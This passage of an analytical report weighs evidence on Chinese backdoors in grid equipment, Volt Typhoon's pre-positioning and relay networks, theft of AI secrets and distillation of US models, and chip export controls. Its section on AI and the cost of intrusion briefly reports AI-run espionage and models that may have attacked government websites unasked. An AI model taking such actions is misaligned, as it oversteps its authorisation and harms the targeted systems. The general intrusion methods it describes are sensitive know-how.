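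The Energy Department has never published what Sandia found, if it found anything. WAPA's chief executive told VICE that the matter was critical electric infrastructure information, a category the department can withhold from the public. Jim Cai, JSHP's North American representative, denied that the company's equipment contained a back door, though he believed the department suspected one. In Global Times' *Chinese transformer provider clarifies foreign media report* (2020), unnamed insiders called the story one of many American moves against Chinese technology companies. VICE also considered whether the government wanted to copy the design or use the transformer in a research program, but most experts it consulted thought both unlikely.

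On May 1, 2020, President Trump signed an order restricting grid equipment from foreign adversaries. Ten days later Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, wrote that the discovery of a back door in a Chinese transformer had prompted it. Conway and colleagues looked for a link between the order and the supposed discovery and found none. They gave Weiss's claim a credibility score of zero, which on their scale means "cannot be determined," as he had supplied no source or technical detail for them to assess. An improbable claim would have scored one, so VICE was wrong to treat the zero as a refutation.

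The Biden administration suspended the order in early 2021. Middendorf (2021) criticized the suspension in *Could China Hack Our Electric Grid?*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation. If a real back door had led to the order, the new administration would have had good reason to keep it in force. But it may have had other reasons for suspending the order, so the suspension is only weak evidence against Weiss's claim.

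The lack of a warning to other owners is stronger evidence that the government did not find a remote off switch in the JSHP transformer. If it had, it would presumably have wanted the owners of the company's other transformers to check theirs. JSHP's American partner had said in its bid for the WAPA contract that more than a hundred were operating in the United States and Canada, but some industry officials told E&E News that federal leaders had never alerted the major power companies. The government might have warned a few owners in secret, but buyers in general did not behave as if they had heard of such a find. On Mabee's figures, imports of Chinese transformers above 100 megavolt-amperes rose from 25 in 2019 to 54 in 2020.

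### The source behind "known to have been installed"

Harris and Harris support their statement about back doors in transformers with a link to *"A Cyber Pearl Harbor"*, an item from the Christian news outlet CBN News. The item relies on Weiss, who says the United States has already discovered back-door electronics in a Chinese transformer. It cites no document or official confirming the discovery. The energy journalist Llewellyn King adds that the Energy Department would not comment when he asked about the missing transformer, which he took as a sign that "there must be fire."

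Weiss's account has also changed. In May 2020 he wrote that tests at a utility's site had revealed the extra electronics, and that the transformer was now at a government installation. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the JSHP transformer had gone straight from the port to Sandia. Alrich (2020), a blogger who follows grid security, pointed out that it had never reached the utility that had supposedly tested it. By January 2021 Weiss was saying that the back door had been in an earlier JSHP transformer at the Ault substation. Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today* gives this first discovery as the reason the Energy Department intercepted the next large Chinese transformer. Alrich (2021) objected that Weiss offered no evidence for the new version either, and asked why WAPA had not canceled the second order if it was worried about a back door.

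Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, is the one better witness. In an interview on July 16, 2021, he said that the laboratory had found hardware in the transformer that "had the ability for somebody in China to switch it off." Mabee quotes him in his complaint. The CBN item cannot have relied on this interview, because the website Faithwire had published the same text three days earlier in *The Weak Link* (Burke, 2021).

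Saddler's former job makes his statement worth taking seriously, but the statement does not confirm Weiss's. Weiss says the back door was in the transformer at Ault, while Saddler says it was in the one that went to Sandia. In the passage Mabee quotes, Saddler does not describe the hardware or explain how he knew about it. Some transformers have networked monitoring systems, some of which can control cooling fans, so the "hardware" with remote access may have been something the buyer ordered. Conway and colleagues suggest that unexpected parts may also be cheap counterfeits that criminals sold to manufacturers, rather than tools for spying or sabotage.

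A former White House official says investigators found such hardware, but the government has not confirmed it. Harris and Harris therefore overstate the evidence when they write "are known", and the item they link to is weaker evidence than Saddler's interview.

### Radios in inverters and batteries

Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. They matter to AI data centers mainly because large battery systems need them, and the United States depends on China more for batteries than for any other power equipment.

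In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take apart grid equipment to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters (republished by EMSNow as *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters*). Utilities usually install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, and an undocumented radio could bypass them. One source said that over nine months experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

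The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "a weird story." The report gave no model number or photograph, so nobody else could look for the same part. It is unclear whether the radios were active. A maker might have used one circuit board in several products and carelessly left an unused radio out of the manual, without hostile intent.

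In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, members of Congress treated the report as settled, writing that Reuters had "revealed" undisclosed communication devices in equipment across the country (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The following month, pv magazine (2026) reported that U.S. authorities had found no definitive evidence of hidden devices. The two sources may still be right, since the authorities may have examined other units or applied a stricter test, but the original claim remains without public confirmation. Suspicious components found in Denmark do not confirm it either, because a Danish trade group ruled out any link to the American reports.

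A manufacturer may not need a hidden radio to disable an inverter. Most modern inverters are permanently connected to their makers' servers, according to experts at Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity in Swissinfo's *Cyber flaws in solar systems pose risks to Swiss power grid*. The maker can use this connection to maintain the inverter or switch it off. During a commercial dispute, one Chinese manufacturer remotely disabled large numbers of inverters in the United States and other countries, and owners saw the message "Not allowed to use." Huawei, which makes more than half of the inverters newly installed in Switzerland, told Swiss television that customers operate its systems themselves and can run them offline. Cybersecurity experts say offline operation is often impractical.

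Outsiders can sometimes use the same connection. According to Root.cz's *Přihlášení bez hesla*, a German researcher found a login flaw that gave access to administrators' accounts in the cloud service of Sungrow, another Chinese manufacturer. An intruder could have used those accounts to turn inverters and batteries on or off, or to install altered firmware. The researcher says Sungrow fixed the flaw within a day, and the article mentions no attack that used it. Owners of battery systems have at least as much reason to worry about these documented connections as about secret radios, and can do more about them. The Energy Department, for instance, suggests hiring US-based companies for operation and maintenance.

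### Published evidence from a router maker

The evidence of a hidden function is stronger for some Chinese-made routers. In 2026 the security firm VulnCheck found hidden remote-control programs in the firmware of routers from Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT), according to Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide*. One program, present in the firmware of 20 models, regularly contacted a server and accepted commands from it. VulnCheck imitated that server and took control of its own test router, which proved that the function worked.

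VulnCheck published the names of affected models, so others can repeat the work. The researchers also bought an $88 router sold under another brand name and found that ZBT had made it. Its firmware dated from 2019 and contained two more hidden programs. Conway and colleagues may therefore be too confident that a device will be detected when it contacts its controller. Detection requires someone to monitor the traffic, and few owners of a cheap router do. A substation or AI data center should have the people and software to do so.

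It is unclear who ordered the surveillance or why, though it seems to be aimed at the Chinese domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware. The routers are also not the equipment that runs a large AI cluster. But the case shows that hidden remote control can remain in exported Chinese products for years, and that independent researchers can document it without secret intelligence.

### The chip that manages the server

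Altering a server's BMC, the small management chip on its board, could do more damage inside an AI data center than altering a router. The BMC checks temperature, voltage, power and memory errors, communicates directly with the hardware on the board, and can read the firmware that connects that hardware to the operating system. Because the BMC works below the operating system, security software on the server may not detect what it does, and reinstalling the operating system would not necessarily remove an intruder from it.

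Harris and Harris say that the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 percent of the world's BMC chips, and that its chips are in every one of Nvidia's DGX AI servers. An attacker who altered ASPEED's designs could compromise many servers without choosing a target in advance. The BMC in Nvidia's more recent Blackwell systems is modular, which should make it easier to replace.

If ASPEED supplies 70 percent of the world market for BMCs, many Chinese servers probably contain its chips too. A Chinese agency that altered all of the chips would therefore put a weakness in its own country's data centers, which foreign intelligence services might find and use. The agency could make the back door work only in certain servers, but it would then need to know more about those servers. The altered chips would also need a way to receive commands, which is harder when an operator keeps its BMCs on a separate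 management network with no direct route to the internet.

ASPEED is not a Chinese company, so a rule against Chinese suppliers would not solve this problem. Chinese intelligence would have to recruit someone inside ASPEED, break into its systems or tamper with the firmware that other companies install on its chips. The company's position makes an attempt plausible, but Harris and Harris offer no evidence that anyone has succeeded.

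Harris and Harris also worry that ASPEED is starting to use open-source processor designs based on RISC-V, a standard in which Chinese organizations have invested heavily. They say ASPEED's version has received very little security review, which would be a good reason to examine it. But Chinese investment in the wider RISC-V industry does not by itself give anyone access to ASPEED's chips. In the long term, they want a simple American replacement that outsiders can easily audit. Until then, they recommend that server suppliers disclose where their BMCs come from, and that buyers use more than one supplier, including for firmware.

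### Capability, presence and intent

People who argue about tampered components often confuse three claims that need separate evidence: that somebody could misuse a device, that a particular device contains something that should not be there, and that a state put it there to spy or do damage.

| Case | Capability | Presence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer at Sandia | Possible, depending on its connections | One former official reports a find; no published part or test | Unknown |
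| Inverters and batteries | Shown: a maker has switched off inverters remotely | Two unnamed sources report hidden devices; US authorities found no definitive evidence | Commercial in the known shutdown; otherwise unknown |
| ZBT routers | Shown in VulnCheck's test | Published and repeatable | Unclear |
| ASPEED BMCs | High for anyone who controls the chip | No reported case | ASPEED is a plausible target, but there is no known operation |

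Harris and Harris slip from saying that Chinese-made parts in substations "can be used" as back doors to saying, in the next sentence, that back doors are known to exist. The headline of Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations* could lead readers to make the same mistake. The article cites a US intelligence report's assessment that China's leading position in advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks." That assessment concerns capability and does not confirm that anyone has altered a transformer.

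The US government's latest order on grid equipment, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), says such equipment "might have digital backdoors" but does not report finding any. The order is not evidence that a back door exists, though officials might know of one and keep it secret. It covers many kinds of equipment that AI sites use, including substation transformers, battery storage, backup generators and programmable logic controllers, but only where they serve the high-voltage grid or, for some backup power systems, critical infrastructure.

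Proof that equipment could be used for spying or sabotage can be enough to justify precautions. *Executive Order 14420 Restricts Foreign Equipment in the U.S. Bulk-Power System* (Wilson, Penny and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Energy Department can require owners to isolate, monitor or replace equipment they have already installed. The department does not have to find an implant first, because the legal test is whether the equipment poses an undue risk. A data center owner can likewise disconnect a remote link it does not need, whatever the manufacturer intended. To accuse China of sabotage or retaliate for it, however, a government would need the altered part and good evidence of who ordered the change.

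## Chinese intelligence access to US infrastructure and AI companies

China's best-documented access to American infrastructure came through stolen passwords and flaws in network equipment, and involved no altered components. There is less public evidence about AI companies. It includes trade secret thefts and large-scale copying of AI models' outputs, but no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.

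### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, traces the group's activity on Guam and the US mainland back to mid-2021. Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, exposed the group in May 2023. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

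The fullest official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other partners. The agencies confirmed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had broken into the networks of several organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. They stated with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining access in peacetime so that it could disrupt systems later. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, since early 2019 or before.

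The group usually enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or other device that faces the internet. It then looks for an administrator's password to reach the domain controller, the server that checks logins. There it copies the database of user names and scrambled passwords, and probably cracks the passwords on its own computers. Its operators rarely install malware, and instead log in as real employees and use tools already on the network. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours.

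All this happens on the office network. To stop a pump or open a breaker, an intruder has to cross into the computers that control machinery (operational technology). In one confirmed case, Volt Typhoon had reached one control system and could have moved to a second. CISA reports that in other cases the group had passwords that would have let it tamper with server-room cooling or with energy and water controls. The agencies do not report that it used this access to break anything.

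### The case for pre-positioning

Officials infer Volt Typhoon's purpose from its targets and behavior. Some targets, such as small water utilities, have few secrets worth stealing. After the group obtained working passwords, it did little except explore the network and return for newer ones. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. Security companies also saw it become inactive after taking passwords, without removing other data, which suggests that it wasn't looking for documents.

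This argument is strong for water and power companies but weaker for telecommunications providers and defense contractors, whose networks hold plenty of intelligence. Bamber and Shelley call the whole campaign espionage and list data theft as part of it, but they also report the assessment that China was preparing to disrupt services in a conflict over Taiwan. China may want both to collect intelligence and to be able to disrupt services. Preparing an attack also does not mean that Beijing has decided to carry it out, since armed forces routinely plan for wars they hope to avoid.

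China denies the accusation and describes the affair as a politically motivated disinformation campaign. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the American claims "extremely irresponsible" and accused the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself, according to *FBI*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. The article reports no other explanation from China for the intrusions.

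In October 2026 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing," according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. He was speaking about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that US and allied agencies accuse of supplying tools and servers for such intrusions. Two months earlier, American authorities had disrupted another China-backed operation, which used hijacked internet-connected devices in a years-long campaign against key industries and federal agencies (Jones 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

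### What the authorities removed, and what replaced it

Volt Typhoon used to disguise the origin of its traffic by routing it through the KV botnet, a collection of hijacked Cisco and Netgear routers in homes and small offices. The routers were too old to receive security updates. The FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the botnet in the winter of 2023–24, but this did not invalidate the passwords the group had already stolen.

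Volt Typhoon had begun building a replacement relay network before the takedown, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, named the network Silent Train and described it in October 2026. An operator starts from a rented server outside the United States and connects to the victim through a chain of hijacked devices. In the early chains, the group used each home router for one session and then restored it to its original state. It later added business equipment as the last link before the victim.

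According to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), Volt Typhoon can assemble a new chain in less than two minutes, and a session lasts about four hours on average. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a chain can have up to six links and that the group never uses the same route twice. Blocking the addresses from yesterday's attack therefore gives a defender almost no protection, and the FBI has no standing network to seize.

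Black Lotus Labs has warned hundreds of victims, including telecommunications providers, defense contractors, universities, IT firms and organizations in the water, energy and rail sectors. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, cautions that his team saw only part of the activity. The number of victims warned is also a poor measure of damage, because a warned organization may have lost anything from a few passwords to control of its pumps.

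The group has also shifted its targets inside networks to central management software, which lets one administrator control many devices. It exploited zero-days, flaws still unknown to the maker, in at least four such products. An intruder in the management system does not have to move from machine to machine, and leaves fewer traces. Help Net Security also reports that the group used Silent Train to take data out of victims' networks, which fits espionage better than the quiet behavior the agencies described in 2024.

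### Salt Typhoon and the telephone networks

Salt Typhoon is a separate Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies. In April 2025, Harris and Harris listed the infiltration of major US broadband providers among the successes of Chinese hackers. Phone and internet companies carry information that any intelligence service would want, so these intrusions can be explained without assuming that China is preparing for a war.

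Surveillance of employees is a particular risk for AI companies, because a spy who knows whom an engineer calls, and how often, can work out which teams matter and whom to approach. An intruder who controls a carrier's equipment might also be able to cut customers off from a data center that has no second carrier.

### A data center with its own power plant

If Volt Typhoon or a similar group blacked out part of the American grid, an AI campus with its own gas turbines would keep running as long as it had gas. But pipeline companies use computers to control the gas supply, and those computers could also be attacked. If the campus's cooling towers draw on a local water utility, an attack on the utility could stop the site even while it still had electricity. Stored fuel and water would delay a shutdown in either case.

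An intruder could also attack the campus directly instead of going through the utilities. A private power plant adds more controllers, and usually a maintenance contractor with remote access to them. The intruder could break into a firewall, steal an administrator's password and use it on the cooling or power controls, which is almost the same route that CISA describes. Volt Typhoon has tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment that shared a login system with the office. An operator can close this route by giving the control equipment its own login system on a separate network. Black Lotus Labs' list of victims includes IT firms but no AI data center.

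The site would stay down longer if the attacker destroyed equipment. Engineers can often reload a controller's software in days, while a burned-out transformer may take years to replace. By the depreciation method used earlier for the $20,000 attack, a one-week outage at a $2 billion site costs about $8 million in idle capital, compared with $200 million for six months. To match the physical attack, hackers would have to make machines wreck themselves, for example by running chips without coolant while disabling the automatic shutdown, which is harder than switching something off.

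With access to the grid, China could cause a regional blackout that disrupts many data centers at once, rather than attacking a single building. But the blackout would also hit homes and hospitals, so China could hardly pass it off as an accident or keep it from escalating. Officials expect such an attack only in a major crisis or war. Volt Typhoon therefore shows that American infrastructure is exposed in wartime, but it is weaker evidence that China could quietly hold back a particular AI project in peacetime.

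### What "penetrated" could mean at an AI company

Harris and Harris judge that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer, which matches what a former defense official with long counterintelligence experience told them. They add that other countries probably have too.

"Penetrated" can describe very different situations, from a researcher telling a contact about training methods over lunch to a hacker being able to copy the model weights. The industry has thousands of employees and contractors, so it would be surprising if Chinese intelligence had no source at any of these companies. It is much less certain that Chinese intelligence can take whatever it wants from them.

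Harris and Harris's boldest claim is that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They say insiders told them this during an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, but they do not name a model, a company, a date or a country. One researcher said his colleagues suspected that China was spying on everything and joked that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

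According to a former OpenAI researcher, the company had two security flaws. One could have given users access to the weights of its most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers without detection. He said staff had reported the flaws but the company left them open for months, and he did not know whether it ever fixed them. He did not say that anyone had used the flaws.

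Training methods may be easier to steal than weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Server security cannot prevent that conversation. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States should assume China already knows every algorithmic secret its AI companies have, and has passed them on to Chinese firms. They admit they have no specific information about which firms.

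That assumption may be sensible for someone designing a secure facility, who has to prepare for the worst, but it is a poor estimate of what China actually knows. Their main public example of a valuable insight even counts against it, because it comes from a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek published three techniques that they credit with making its V3 model more than ten times as efficient, so Chinese engineers can evidently produce such ideas themselves, not only steal them.

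### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account, prosecutors said. The files described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), the files totaled about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

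Several months after the copying began, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" computing platform and proposed to copy and upgrade it. Late that year he applied to a talent program backed by the Chinese government. He did not tell Google about either company, and prosecutors said an intern scanned Ding's badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China.

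On January 29, 2026, a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

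On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions of former Google engineer Ding but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He ruled this way partly because Ding had finished copying the files by April 2023, while the evidence about his later plans dated from September to December. The judge also wrote that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the order).

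On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Chhabria thought the recommended range of zero to six months was too lenient. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing the rest, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

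In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up program that had invested in it) and three related companies. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI has "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets" (AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The department accuses the companies of taking part in the theft or benefiting from it, but it does not have to prove a state's role to a jury, so the sanctions do not supply the proof that the judge found missing.

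On the current record, Ding stole for private gain. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had proved he used them commercially. The Chinese state might still have benefited if Zhisuan had succeeded. But a government that waits for engineers to bring home what they have taken poses a different danger from an intelligence service that directs them. Harris and Harris, writing before the trial, listed the case among Chinese efforts to spy on American companies.

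### Microsoft's key and the copying of model outputs

The clearest theft by Chinese state-backed hackers that Harris and Harris list happened in 2023, when hackers obtained a signing key from Microsoft. Online services use such keys to certify that logins are genuine, so a thief who has one can forge logins that the service will accept. Harris and Harris write that the key gave the hackers full access to sensitive encrypted data on cloud servers. They do not say that the hackers took any part of an AI model, but AI developers also store their work in the cloud, and the case shows that a careful customer can still lose data through its cloud provider's mistake.

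OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a Chinese hacking group had tried to get into OpenAI employees' accounts by sending them deceptive emails. The report is good evidence that Chinese hackers were interested in OpenAI, but it does not show that they succeeded.

The most extensive recent disclosure concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one. NSA's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint September advisory with CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models. According to the advisory, the companies had collected billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, through millions of requests since late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government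 probably knew about the campaigns.

The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared the accounts among developers and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations," which hid where the requests came from. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies especially wanted the models' step-by-step reasoning. By mid-2026 one of them, Z.AI, had gathered billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

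Distillation violates the providers' terms of use but does not require breaking into a server. It copies some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. If these six companies already had the weights of the models they were copying, they would have had little need for such a large and conspicuous operation. That counts against the idea that Chinese intelligence steals every leading model and hands it to Chinese industry. It does not rule out theft, since an agency could keep stolen weights to itself.

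| Case | What was taken | Role of the Chinese state | Frontier model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Documents on Google's AI chips and clusters | Judge found insufficient proof of intent to benefit it; appeal pending | No |
| Microsoft key, 2023 | Signing key that opened cloud data | State-backed hackers | None reported |
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nothing reported | Chinese hacking group | None reported |
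| Distillation, since late 2024 | Model outputs | Probably aware, according to US agencies | No |
| Insiders' accounts to Gladstone, before 2024 | Weights | Insiders blame unspecified states | Claimed, without details |

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against the theft of model weights than it would be against the theft of machinery, because a company may never notice that its weights were copied. A company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency that learns of the theft may want to protect its source.

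### Pressure on researchers with family in China

Harris and Harris worry most about employees whom China can threaten. According to intelligence professionals they interviewed, Chinese agencies try to make people in the United States collect information, starting with small punishments such as limits on a relative's health care or career. If that fails, they may confiscate property, imprison relatives or intimidate people on American soil. A senior researcher at a leading AI company said that well over half of such researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals.

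A former senior national security executive said that when a power cut took down the internet on most of the Berkeley campus, Chinese students in a dormitory panicked because they had to check in with someone at set times. If a student missed a check-in, the executive said, "maybe your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up." A student adviser had told American counterintelligence about the incident.

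The story passed through at least two people before it was published, and the word "maybe" suggests that the speaker was illustrating the kind of penalty the students feared. He also does not describe any of the students as an AI researcher. A claim closer to AI came from a former senior intelligence official, who said that China had acquired unpublished Google research, in cases that are not public, and had made it widely available to university students. He did not say whether anyone had coerced an employee to get it.

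Harris and Harris link to several public documents in this passage, including the Justice Department's filing against Ding. The filing supports the general point that insiders steal but not the claim about coercion, since prosecutors described a man who wanted to run his own company. The study documents no case in which a threat to family made an AI researcher hand over secrets, though Chinese agencies may well make such threats, and the interviewees had professional experience of countering those agencies.

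### The case against suspicion by origin

Former officers told Harris and Harris that Chinese intelligence targets people by ethnicity, including American citizens with relatives or money in China. Harris and Harris do not go so far as to say that employers should treat all such people as risks. They call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI and acknowledge that strict vetting would slow research and cause companies to lose some of their best people.

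One problem is arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that a company employs 400 researchers with family in China and that two of them pass on secrets. A screening test catches 80 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent. On average it would flag 1.6 spies and about 20 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged researcher is a spy is

1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 19.9) ≈ 7 percent.

A company that dismissed everyone on the list would lose about 20 loyal researchers and might still employ a spy. If insights really pass from one expert to another in ten minutes, the dismissals could also help China. A researcher who can no longer work in the United States might take a job in Beijing and legally bring years of knowledge there.

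Courts have to deal with the same suspicion. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later called the case a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence for one part of the crime (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). But in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Law360 reports. The case shows how readily a jury may infer loyalty to a government from business plans in China, though one case cannot establish how often prosecutors overreach.

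Ding's conduct was a better warning sign than his nationality. He moved hundreds of confidential files to a private account, worked for two outside companies without telling his employer, and had someone else use his badge. Software that detects large transfers would work the same way for employees of any nationality. It would also catch people who steal for money or for another country, whom a check on Chinese relatives would miss. It would not stop someone from revealing a secret in a ten-minute conversation, so companies also have to limit who learns which secrets.

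### AI and the cost of an intrusion

So far, the number of skilled people available has limited operations like Volt Typhoon's. Someone has to study each victim's network, test passwords and clean up afterward. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by AI, which suggests that AI is easing this limit. AI systems may also attempt intrusions that nobody asked for. In September 2026 OpenAI said its advanced models might have targeted US government websites, Nextgov/FCW reported.

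The gain depends on how much work remains for people. If AI does a share *a* of the work and human time is the only limit, the same team can run 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as many operations. That is twice as many at 50 percent, ten times as many at 90 percent and a hundred times as many at 99 percent. Automating the last few tasks that need a person therefore increases output more than automating the first ones.

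As with altered transformers, the risk of discovery grows with the number of attempts. If defenders notice 1 percent of sessions, a group that runs 40 has about a one-in-three chance of discovery, and a group that runs 400 has a 98 percent chance. A group that wants to stay unnoticed in a power company for five years may prefer to run few sessions. Cheap labor is more useful to thieves who do not mind getting caught, and to groups attacking small utilities that have nobody watching the network.

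American AI companies can refuse to serve Chinese hackers, but the distillation campaigns show how hard this is to enforce. The resellers that hid the origin of millions of training requests could also hide requests from hackers. Hackers could also run a Chinese model on their own computers, where no American provider would see the activity.

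## What China's AI infrastructure is exposed to

China makes its own transformers and batteries, but its AI companies still rely on foreign technology for their chips. The United States and its allies can withhold the best AI chips, the memory inside them, the machines that make them and the software for designing them. American agencies keep their operations secret, so it is much harder to say what they have tampered with or broken into in China.

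### What Chinese chipmakers cannot yet replace

An AI accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. China can make the processors in limited numbers but has barely begun to make HBM.

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, many of them from the Dutch company ASML. Since 2019 the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC therefore uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, each of which can introduce defects that ruin the chip. Only about 40 percent of the chips made this way are usable, half the normal rate, according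 to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

That share, known as the yield, may not have improved much lately. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had already raised the yield of its Ascend line from 20 to 40 percent. But newer Ascend chips may be harder to make, so SMIC could have made some progress even if the yield stayed flat.

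Goujon and colleagues estimate how many Ascend processors China could make in 2027. With the worst yield they consider, and a quarter of China's advanced capacity devoted to AI chips, the total is about 1.2 million. With a 50 percent yield and half the capacity, it could exceed 6 million. Output rises in proportion to both, so the fivefold difference implies a worst-case yield of about 20 percent. At the current 40 percent, China could make

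1.2 million × (40 ÷ 20) = 2.4 million

processors with a quarter of its capacity, or 4.8 million with half. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and has expanded since. A count of chips also flatters China, because Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could hold output below even these numbers. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, control about 85 percent of the HBM market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but press reports had revealed the plan six months earlier, and Rhodium Group says this gave Huawei ample time to build a stockpile. When the stockpile runs out, Huawei will need a Chinese supplier. The leading candidate, ChangXin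 Memory Technologies (CXMT), aimed to start mass production of HBM3, an older generation, in 2026. If CXMT could supply enough for only a million accelerators, any processors made beyond that number would go unused.

CXMT has done better with ordinary memory. Its products are now two to three years behind the best, and its share of world production capacity has risen from 10 percent to more than 16 percent since 2024. This business gives it money and experience for HBM, though Goujon and colleagues regard its HBM plans as unproven.

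Chinese factories also depend on foreign machines for most other steps. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. But sales in China by the five leading foreign suppliers have shrunk by about 3 percent a year since mid-2024, while the top five Chinese suppliers have grown by 36 percent a year. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese suppliers would overtake foreign ones in about three years. They would probably take longer in lithography, since Naura, the Chinese supplier with the widest range, makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines.

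Chip designers face a similar problem with electronic design automation, the software they use to lay out billions of transistors and check the design before manufacture. The United States and its partners have a monopoly on these tools, according to Goujon and colleagues. A cut-off would make new chips harder to design but would not affect finished ones.

### US export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It relaxed the rules in January 2026 to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use and that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips first.

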